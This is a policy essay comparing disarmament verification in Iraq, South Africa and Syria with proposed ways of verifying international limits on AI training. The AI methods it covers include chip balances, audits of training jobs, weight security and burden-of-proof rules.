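Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235, and declares that it made 500 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. That product contains 450 kilograms of uranium-235, so the leftover 99.5 tonnes should contain 261 kilograms, or about 0.26 per cent. If the measurement of the leftovers is wrong by 0.02 percentage points, the calculated total is off by about 20 kilograms of uranium-235, most of what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

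The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), written before South Africa admitted to having built nuclear weapons, reported an apparent discrepancy in the uranium balance at the country's pilot enrichment plant. The plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium reasonably well but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the depleted uranium, which had little financial value. One inspector in the PNNL recordings said that "you couldn't do any U235 balance" because nearly all the material was in the leftover depleted uranium.

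The inspectors got around this by working out how much the plant could have produced. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. When the IAEA team considered these insufficient, South Africa added accounting records, figures for electricity consumption since 1980 and the flows of uranium between facilities. The team compared these with one another and closely examined periods when production had fluctuated. A plant that had secretly made extra bomb material should have used more electricity, or run on days when its records showed it shut down.

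South Africa's inspection agreement required it to keep such records for only five years, but by luck many survived from the mid-1970s. After four more visits and a review of thousands of records, the IAEA team found explanations for a large part of the discrepancy. Technical reports described chemical losses specific to the plant's process. In September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that both the balance and the declared production of highly enriched uranium were consistent with the evidence.

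Inspectors could also trace that uranium through the weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Corporation had supplied it to Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the devices, and both kept accounts of the transfers. The team compared Armscor's dismantling records with the corporation's books and concluded that Armscor had returned all of the uranium. It also checked identification numbers on surviving bomb parts against log books from when the weapons were built.

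South Africa also had no records of dismantling the first device or the early experimental ones, or of how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experiments. Its officials said they had thought of the uranium as ordinary metal. The inspectors accepted the missing uranium figures because a state cannot make a nuclear bomb explode with natural or depleted uranium alone. They recommended that South Africa keep its archive for another three months in case of further questions, then destroy the remaining design drawings. The drawings could help somebody build another bomb, whereas records of quantities helped to verify disarmament.

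A discrepancy also remained at a second, larger enrichment plant. The IAEA gave it lower priority because the plant was designed to make low-enriched uranium for power stations, which is unsuitable for bombs without further enrichment. Heinonen (2014) notes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that checks on how much low-enriched uranium South Africa had made continued after the 1993 report. The IAEA did not publish the size of either discrepancy in its two reports, so outsiders could not judge how lenient the agency was being.

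The standard looks looser than the "high degree of assurance" that Blix demanded of Iraq ten years later, even though Blix was also running the IAEA in 1993. There were good reasons to treat the two states differently. South Africa let inspectors into every place they asked to see, promised continued access, and had most of the critical material in locked storage. The remaining error was also in the part of the account where mistakes were most likely and least dangerous.

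But South Africa had not been fully open. In 1992 it refused to name the foreign suppliers of some of its uranium and withheld the shipping documents. That year it also described an abandoned project on the Cape coast as a research reactor, and only later disclosed that the reactor could have produced plutonium and tritium for weapons. At Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, inspectors visited a military building, took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing. As far as anyone knows, the finding was accurate, but South Africa had dug two shafts there in the 1970s for nuclear tests.

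The IAEA team's 1992 conclusion that it had found no evidence of missing uranium in South Africa held up well. The team could conclude very little from finding nothing about the history of the weapons programme, because South Africa had built six bombs and had not yet disclosed them.

### Syria's declaration

In September 2013, Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. A few weeks earlier, a sarin attack had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States had threatened to respond with air strikes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, received Syria's initial declaration on 23 October (OPCW, 2023). Much of the declaration proved correct. Syria gave up the chemicals it had declared, other countries destroyed the ones shipped abroad, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production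 facilities.

Inspectors could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Bashar al-Assad's government had amended it 20 times by the time it fell in December 2024, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The government first declared four chemical warfare agents, then added a fifth after consulting the OPCW. Almost three years into that process, inspectors' samples still contained four agents whose presence Syria had not adequately explained, according to the British website Al-Bab (2020).

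In May 2026, 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had listed as unresolved were still open, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria had either not declared or not shown it had destroyed.

This superficially resembles Iraq's list of unaccounted-for weapons, but the case against Syria was much stronger because the samples contradicted its declaration. Syrian forces also used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*), three years after Syria had supposedly surrendered its chemical weapons, so the government must have kept some or made more.

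Admitting this would have given investigators evidence of Assad's crimes. Refusing also brought a small penalty. In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. According to the OPCW (2025), they would restore these rights only when its director-general reported that Syria had completed all the required measures, including settling every open question about the declaration.

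Syria's new government could blame everything on its predecessor, so disclosures that would have incriminated Assad helped to show that it was different. From March 2025 it let OPCW teams visit suspected sites, collect samples and interview former weapons experts. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. The OPCW began to reassess the whole programme (OPCW 2026), including a new inventory of sites, equipment and munitions, instead of just adding to the old declaration.

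At one site, inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels and found two chemical warfare agents. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). By June, Syria's UN ambassador said his government had handed over more than 60,000 pages.

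Syria amended the declaration again that month, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two sites where it was storing the new finds, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that in early November a team identified what it believed was more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

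These discoveries prove that Assad's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors had good reason to keep the Syrian file open, although Russia told the Security Council in September 2026 that the OPCW had artificially dragged it out for more than ten years. The finds do not yet show that the missing quantities were as large as the OPCW feared. The bombs destroyed in August were empty, and dozens of munitions cannot by themselves account for large quantities of agent. Poor bookkeeping may still explain some of the gap.

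Inspectors in Syria still face problems despite access and goodwill. In January 2026 they went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials said somebody had taken them to a scrap yard, where they were reportedly destroyed, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The army opened an investigation. If the report is true, this is a small new case of unsupervised destruction, and inspectors may never learn what the cylinders held.

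Israeli air strikes on chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall may have destroyed evidence along with weapons. Security threats also forced the OPCW team to leave Syria for several weeks in spring 2026. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe the country would ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration".

The treaty's members have in effect accepted this. In November 2025 they allowed the OPCW's Executive Council to restore Syria's rights on the basis of progress. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had not yet completed any of the measures originally required. The Council still restored Syria's rights by consensus in July and urged the country to keep looking. Iraq never got such a reward for partial progress.

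### What made the difference

The table lists Syria separately before and after the change of government because the conditions for inspecting the same weapons programme changed.

| | Iraq, nuclear | South Africa | Syria under Assad | Syria since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Many papers hidden until 1995, some burned | Uranium records kept, most weapons papers destroyed | Many withheld | Over 60,000 pages handed over by June 2026 |
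| Traceability of the material | High | High for bomb material, poor for depleted uranium | Low, though samples revealed undeclared agents | Low, and air strikes may have destroyed evidence |
| Access | Often obstructed in the 1990s, good in 2002–03 | Every site requested | Limited | Good, but interrupted by security threats |
| Gain from candour | No assured relief from sanctions | A way out of nuclear isolation | Little, and a risk of prosecution | Treaty rights restored and a break with Assad |
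| What inspectors concluded | No sign of weapons or a revived programme, file still open | Declared bomb material consistent with production | Declaration not accurate or complete | Hidden weapons found, most issues still open |

Three countries are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since favourable conditions tended to occur together. South Africa had good records, traceable material and a reason to be candid, and it gave inspectors open access. Its success does not show whether inspectors could have confirmed its disarmament if one of these had been missing.

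Comparisons within a country are more useful than comparisons between countries because they hold more things constant. The same Iraqi government hid its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, destroyed papers from all three and had the same doubts about being rewarded. Inspectors still got much further with the nuclear programme, which suggests that the material itself made a large difference. The comparison is imperfect because Iraq had never finished a nuclear weapon, so there were no bombs to account for.

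Syria shows how much can change when a government has a reason to cooperate. Inspectors found more in 18 months than Assad's government had been willing to show them for years, even though the old chemicals were no easier to trace. The new government improved access and supplied documents at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. It was also exposing its predecessor's secrets. Assad had to fear prosecution, so the same offer of restored rights might not have persuaded him.

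The cases also differ in how well anyone can check the inspectors' conclusions. After the invasion of Iraq and the fall of Assad in Syria, investigators could search both countries without obstruction from the former governments. No comparable search took place in South Africa. But the African National Congress, which took power in 1994 and had no obvious reason to protect the old government's secrets, has never reported finding a hidden stock, which is fairly good evidence that the IAEA was right.

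## Showing that no prohibited AI training took place

South Africa could show inspectors its uranium, but a government that had promised not to train powerful AI models would have nothing similar to show, because training uses only electricity and computer chip time and produces a file. No international agreement limits such training yet, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might check compliance with one.

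Developers train a model by using many specialised chips to adjust its weights, the numbers that make up the model, usually over weeks or months. Most proposals define prohibited training by the total number of arithmetic operations used. A limit on the model's abilities would address the underlying concern more directly, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

A government that says it has done no prohibited training is making three claims:

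1. The chips it has declared did only permitted work.
2. It has no undeclared computing, meaning AI chips that it holds but has not reported.
3. It no longer holds a forbidden model that it trained in the past.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that no large prohibited run can have happened if every declared chip did only permitted work and no large group of undeclared chips exists. They track chips because stored data and algorithms take up so little space. Their framework therefore does not establish whether an old model still exists. They add that a cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching misuse of declared chips but only a 30 per cent chance of finding hidden ones, the system would catch a careful cheat about 30 per cent of the time.

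### The limits in the 2025 draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. They believe that AI much more capable than humans at every mental task could cause human extinction, and they want to stop anyone from building it until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve any run above 10²² operations in advance, and would check the code against a list of permitted techniques.

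These limits are low enough that the treaty would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in August 2025. Training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The number of chips a run needs follows from simple arithmetic:

*chips needed = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds available)*

Researchers often use Nvidia's H100 chip as a standard unit. It can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft treaty uses to count operations, but chips in a real training run spend some time waiting for data. At a more realistic 400 trillion useful operations a second, one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days, or about 8,000 for a year.

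| Total operations | Treatment in the draft treaty | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Banned | 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ | Banned | 3,200 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on new models starts | 320 |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of existing models starts | 32 |
| 10²² | Monitoring starts | 3 |

To make the lower limits enforceable, Scher and colleagues would require states to keep every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. On optimistic assumptions about the chips' speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

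### What the declared chips were doing

An inspector standing in a declared data centre can count the chips but can't tell by looking at them whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The owner would therefore have to log every job, with its code, its data and the number of chips it used. Inspectors could then draw up a balance for time on the chips:

*chip-days available = confirmed work + idle time + unexplained time*

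Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the 9 million chip-days available over 90 days. The remaining 450,000 chip-days are enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the inspectors can rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations at that site, but not one of 10²⁴.

Inspectors could confirm that a logged job took place by repeating parts of it. The developer would save the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick some of these intervals at random, start from the version saved at the beginning of each, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result roughly matched the next saved version. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results that pass this test, so inspectors would need further tests to detect fakes.

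Repeating a job confirms that it happened but does not show what else the chips did. To check for other work, inspectors could install meters in the data centre that record power use and temperature. If a declared job took 15 days instead of the expected ten, or used far more power than it needed, the chips may have been doing something else as well. Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips to record a random sample of the traffic, then compare it with what the declared job should have produced.

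A simpler approach is to make prohibited training impractical on the chips in question. When thousands of chips train one model together, they must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights. Chips that are only running a finished model mostly need to pass text in and out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently combine for a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the cables but would not need to see any code. The method works only as long as training needs much faster connections than running a model does, and new algorithms could change that.

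Most of the other checks require inspectors to handle a company's most valuable secrets, including its weights and training methods. Coe and Vaynman described the same problem in Iraq, where inspections could not reveal enough about weapons without also revealing too much about Saddam's security. The problem may be easier to solve for computing than it was for Saddam's palaces. Baker and colleagues propose small secure computing centres that both sides guard. The developer would supply its model and code, the inspectors would supply their tests, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. If this worked, inspectors could learn whether a state had complied and almost nothing else.

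Where no method gives enough assurance, Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is the easiest kind of bounded negative to prove, but the owner loses all use of the chips.

Even a small percentage error in these balances is large compared with a single training run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would have needed less than 2 per cent of that.

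A recent proposal for auditing AI companies shows how hard it is to be that precise. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log all their computing, publish about every two weeks how much goes to making models more capable, and let an outside auditor check the figures. They consider their basic method too easy to cheat but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company is determined to mislead. If that means 6 per cent of all its computing, a company the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025 could still misreport the use of about 100,000 chips, enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

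That would not matter much for Dean and Larsen's own purpose, because showing that a company has slowed down is much easier than showing that it did not do one particular thing. In their example, a company that slows down cuts the share of its computing used to make models more capable from about two thirds to a fifth, and an auditor with a 6 per cent error could easily see the difference.

### Looking for undeclared chips

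To find out whether a state has undeclared chips, inspectors could draw up a material balance like the ones they used in Iraq:

*chips made − chips destroyed under supervision − chips seen at declared sites = unaccounted for*

AI inspectors would have a large advantage over the inspectors in Iraq, who had no outside record of how much anthrax Al Hakam had made, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that only ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing them, that TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 per cent of the market for the main processors, and that two or three companies dominate the special memory. Inspectors could use these firms' records to get a total that did not depend on the state under inspection, as the inspectors in Iraq did with Soviet records of Scud deliveries. China's growing domestic chip industry would be harder to check this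 way unless China let inspectors into the factories.

Nobody outside the industry currently has an exact total of the world's AI chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that their combined computing power was equal to that of more than 15 million H100s. It worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies often keep exact sales figures secret, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI later estimated that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

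An error of 1 per cent in that total is 200,000 chips, enough for six simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The real uncertainty is much larger. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's own chips alone ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap large enough for more than 40 such runs. Epoch AI also finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued through 2026, a 1 per cent error would now be about 660,000 chips.

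As with the anthrax, a gap of this size would not mean that anyone was hiding chips. Inspectors under a treaty would also have more exact figures than Epoch AI's estimates, because a factory that gives every chip a serial number can count its output far more exactly than an analyst working from sales revenue. But Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of missing chips, not on their share of the total. An inspector who accounted for 99.8 per cent of 20 million chips would have done excellent work by the standards of the Iraq inspections, but 40,000 chips would still be missing.

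Chips sold before the agreement would cause most of the trouble, since they may have changed hands several times. Under the draft treaty, states would have 120 days to list the chips in every group above the 16-chip limit, with serial numbers where possible. They would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

Scher and colleagues would also forbid states to destroy chips without supervision. Officials would count a broken chip as working until they had certified its destruction. This rule would prevent a repeat of Iraq's mistake in 1991, since scrapping old chips in private would not lower a government's official count. It would do little about chips that companies threw away before the treaty, because an honest owner might have no more proof than Iraq had.

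Inspectors could pick serial numbers from the list at random and ask to see those chips, instead of checking every chip. If 32,000 out of 20 million listed chips had gone missing, a random check of 1,000 would have about an 80 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only 5,400 were missing, the same check would have less than a 25 per cent chance, and inspectors would have to check about 6,000 chips to get back to 80 per cent. Inspectors would also need to watch the factories, because this method can't find chips that were never on the list.

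The alternative is to search for the sites where hidden chips are running. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find from their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find ones with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. At the average power use implied by Epoch AI's January figures, 32,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 megawatts, roughly as much as 17,000 American homes. A site like that needs a large grid connection or its own power station. The 320 chips that could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would use about as much as 170 homes, as many ordinary buildings do.

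A state could also train on chips spread across several connected sites. Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in such distributed training to make covert data centres harder to detect, so they would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings.

People may be a better source of evidence than buildings, because a project with tens of thousands of chips needs builders, electricians, engineers and managers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. They can't say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Iraqi scientists kept silent about the dumping at Radwaniyah for more than a decade, partly out of fear of their own government. A state with the same hold over its engineers might keep a small project secret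 for just as long.

### Falling computing needs

The amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year as developers find better algorithms and data, but all these figures assume that it stays the same. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that now takes 32,000 chips to train in 90 days would take about 5,400 chips after one year, 900 after two and 150 after three.

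The chip balance would have to become more precise at the same pace. If inspectors can tolerate a gap of at most 32,000 chips this year, they can tolerate only 5,400 next year, when there will probably be far more chips in the world to count. Scher and colleagues use an older and lower estimate, a threefold improvement each year. At that rate the limit would still fall, but more slowly, to about 10,700 chips after one year and 3,600 after two.

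Some of these improvements may help a small secret project less than a large open one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new techniques help only a little in small training runs and much more in big ones. In an invented example, a technique saves almost no computation in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A violator with a few hundred chips might therefore not get the full sixfold gain each year. This matters less for a project with several thousand chips, which could still do quite large runs.

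On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of its Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. An agreement that banned only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have allowed some of the year's best models.

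Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models and that the company had been recommending 10²⁵ since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A threshold of 10²⁵ would also reduce the number of chips inspectors have to worry about to 3,200.

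*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it covered most but not all of the released models, so the largest ones may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Both points seem right. The best developers still use enormous numbers of chips, and Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Much of that computing goes into experiments before the final training run, so a hidden project that had to invent its own methods would need many more chips than the balance suggests. But a project that copied published methods could skip most of those experiments.

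An agreement could respond by lowering its threshold every year, but if the threshold fell sixfold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would drop below 10²² within three years, to a level that three chips can reach in 90 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, though they recognise that such a restriction is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview many of them. It would still be even harder to show that none of these people had a forbidden idea than that no forbidden training took place.

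Developers have also discussed limits on things other than computation. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would not go out of date as algorithms improved, because it measures the result of training rather than the computation used. But Kaplan points out that the measure does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would also not help inspectors find a hidden model, since they can only test models they know about.

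### Copies of a forbidden model

Suppose a state trained a model that a new agreement forbids, and now offers to delete it. Inspectors could watch technicians wipe or shred the disks and be certain that those copies were gone, but they would still know almost nothing about whether other copies existed.

A material balance works for missiles because each one destroyed reduces the total by one. Files can be copied without limit, so inspectors have no fixed total from which to subtract the deleted copies. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Showing inspectors the weights, as South Africa showed them the material from its bombs, would not help either. Uranium that inspectors have checked and sealed in a store cannot be in a hidden bomb, but a state that seals its weights may still have a copy somewhere else.

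A complete record of every time anyone read or moved the file could show convincingly that no copy had left the building, but only if inspectors had controlled the record from the day the model was trained. For a model trained before the agreement, the only records would be the owner's, and the owner could have made a copy before the logging began or edited the log afterwards. An honest government would be in roughly the position Iraq was in by 1992, with a true account and no independent evidence for it.

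Protection therefore has to start before or during training. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep weights from leaving a data centre, along with close monitoring of the centre. Baker and colleagues mention encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can read them, which would make a stolen copy useless on any other chip.

Either method would have to be almost perfect. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on security devices that could be attached to AI chips, notes that a cheat would have to tamper with many devices to do large-scale training, but that tampering with one might be enough to get a powerful model out. It proposes thoroughly testing a random one in every 1,000 finished devices. This would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one sabotaged device if a batch contained 1,000 of them, but a 0.1 per cent chance if it contained only one.

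Witnesses are also less likely to help here, because one person can copy a file without telling anybody, while hundreds of people might know about a secret data centre.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by the middle of 2025. Developers had put the weights of many of these online for anyone to download. The draft treaty does not try to recall such models. It would let people go on using them but would ban large amounts of further training on them. Nobody could confirm that no copy survives, so the treaty in effect relies on the claim that nobody has the chips to develop the copies much further.

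This is a sensible substitute when the old models are not dangerous in themselves. It would not be enough for a model that could do serious harm just by running, because running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful model may be dangerous even on a small scale, and that a small operation could go undetected within the power meters' margin of error. Scher and colleagues therefore want an agreement in place before anyone trains such a model. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control how people use chips as well as what they train on them, which would be much more intrusive.

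### Which checks exist

Inspectors could begin some of this work now if governments let them in, but most of the technical methods are still proposals. The table shows how developed the methods were, according to Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues, writing in 2024 and 2025.

| Check | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras and seals | Declared chips are there and have not moved | Ready, given access |
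| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | A violation of any kind | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |
| Satellite images and power data | A large undeclared site | In use, but weak for small sites |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips cannot join a large training run | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating parts of declared jobs | Logged work took place | Needs defences against fakes and a computing centre both sides trust |
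| Power meters and network recorders | Declared work explains what the chips did | Suitable devices and methods of analysis still in development |
| Security features inside chips | The chips ran only what the log says | Limited versions on sale, probably not secure against states |

Cameras and seals have the best record. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world, and inspectors could use the same equipment in data centres.

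Security features inside chips could eventually reveal the most, because they record the computation directly. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips that can keep data secret while processing it and sign a certificate of what they ran. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a trial with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. But these chips have a poor history of resisting attack. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 weaknesses reported in 2024 in comparable products from Intel and AMD. A government would have far more resources than a student. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. At 2023 prices, 4 million new H100s would have cost about $120 billion.

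Scher and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate that chips able to withstand secret attacks by a state would take two to five years to develop. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. They propose stationing inspectors at the data centres until such chips exist. Scher and Thiergart also think that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Early verification therefore depends on governments letting foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites.

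### Anthropic's training delay

A real example of the problem arose in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects that included alignment.

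Nothing suggests that the announcement was false, and no agreement required Anthropic to prove anything. But Anthropic claimed that a certain kind of training did not take place during a certain period, which is the same form of claim that a treaty would require.

Outsiders could check very little of it. Anthropic's existing models remained available, so its chips were still in use, and steady electricity use at a data centre would not show whether the chips were doing any pretraining. A later release date would be weak evidence, because software often comes out six weeks late for other reasons. Kaplan disclosed that public estimates of Anthropic's training runs had been too high, which also suggests that outsiders are poor judges of how the company uses its chips.

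It is also unclear to outsiders what would break the promise. Kaplan's essay included a chart with three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model does not contradict Amodei, since Anthropic may have finished pretraining it before the delay began. But an outsider can't tell from a chart where one model ends and the "next" one starts. To check that there was a delay at all, an outsider would also have to verify that Anthropic had planned to begin in November, which is even harder than verifying a training run.

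People with access to the company could do much better. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They could read the planning documents from before the decision and go through the job logs from November to January. They could compare the logs with the total number of chips Anthropic owned or rented, getting the number of rented chips from the cloud companies. They could also talk to some of the 100 employees who had changed jobs. The claim they would be checking covers one company, a known set of chips and a period of a few weeks, which is about as narrow as a negative claim about AI training can be.

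Even without evaluators, there is some reason to believe the announcement. Many employees would know if it were untrue, and any of them could tell a journalist, so a company has a strong reason not to lie about a voluntary delay. The risk of leaks would offer less protection under a treaty, where a government could threaten to punish anyone who talked.

The question matters most to competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival that slowed down in response to a false announcement could therefore lose much of its position. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than just one-off decisions by individual companies. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI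 could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has said that a joint pause would need a credible way for the leading companies to show that they had slowed down. In early December 2026, a competitor deciding whether to delay its own training still had little evidence beyond Amodei's word.

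## Who should have to prove what in an AI agreement

Even the best inspections would leave some questions about a state's AI chips open, so an agreement would need a rule for which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It could make accusers prove a violation or make the accused prove compliance. It could also shift the burden in steps, first requiring the accused to keep records and answer questions, then requiring accusers to prove their case before anyone imposed severe penalties.

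### Forty thousand missing chips

Suppose factory records show that companies in one country bought 2 million AI chips, each as powerful as an H100, before an agreement began. Inspectors find 1.96 million at declared sites. The government says the companies scrapped the other 40,000, but its only evidence is recyclers' invoices that list the weight of the waste but no serial numbers. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 40,000 chips could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours and reach 10²⁶ in 72 days.

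If the accuser has the burden of proof, the matter goes no further unless someone finds the chips or a witness comes forward. This protects an honest state, but it also lets a cheating state keep the chips without penalty. The rule even encourages bad record-keeping, because a government that destroys its invoices makes the accusation harder to prove.

If the accused state has the burden of proof, it loses whether or not it cheated, because the invoices prove very little. If the penalty is trade sanctions until it accounts for the chips, a cheating state can end them by producing the chips and claiming to have just found them in a warehouse. An honest state has no hidden chips to produce, so its sanctions could last indefinitely. It might be tempted to buy 40,000 chips on the black market, for about $1.25 billion at 2025 prices, and present them as the missing ones. Iraq did something similar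 when it added nose cones to a destruction site to make the count match.

Under the stepped rule, the state must hand over its invoices, name the recyclers and technicians, and open any site inspectors request. If the gap remains, it must accept more inspections and a freeze on new chip deliveries. But other members cannot impose broad sanctions or use force without positive evidence, such as a hidden data centre or a working machine containing a chip with one of the missing serial numbers.

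| Who has the burden | If the state is honest | If the state is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser | Nobody suffers a penalty, though the doubt remains | Other members lose unless somebody finds the chips |
| Accused | The state loses and has no way to recover | The state loses, but can recover by handing over the chips |
| Both, in steps | The state loses some money and privacy | The state has to hide the chips from closer inspection, and other members lose if it succeeds |

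The stepped rule does the least harm to an honest state while still making it hard for a dishonest one to cheat. Blix and Goldsmith arrived at roughly this division in 2003, when Blix described the proof needed to close a file and Goldsmith described the proof needed to go to war. But the Security Council had never written such a rule down, so governments could treat Iraq's failure to meet Blix's demand as if it also met Goldsmith's standard for war.

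### Records, destruction and corrections

Even a limited duty to account for chips is fair only if a state that follows the rules will have the proof when inspectors ask for it. Record-keeping therefore has to start on the first day. Scher and colleagues would send teams that day to every data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, to stop anyone from moving chips out. They expect authorities to register groups of about 100 chips by day 100, and groups of 16 only in the second year. But their draft treaty gives states 120 days to register every group above 16 chips. A government that worked as fast as they expect would miss the deadline for its smallest groups, and if the accused bore a strict burden of proof, that could count against it.

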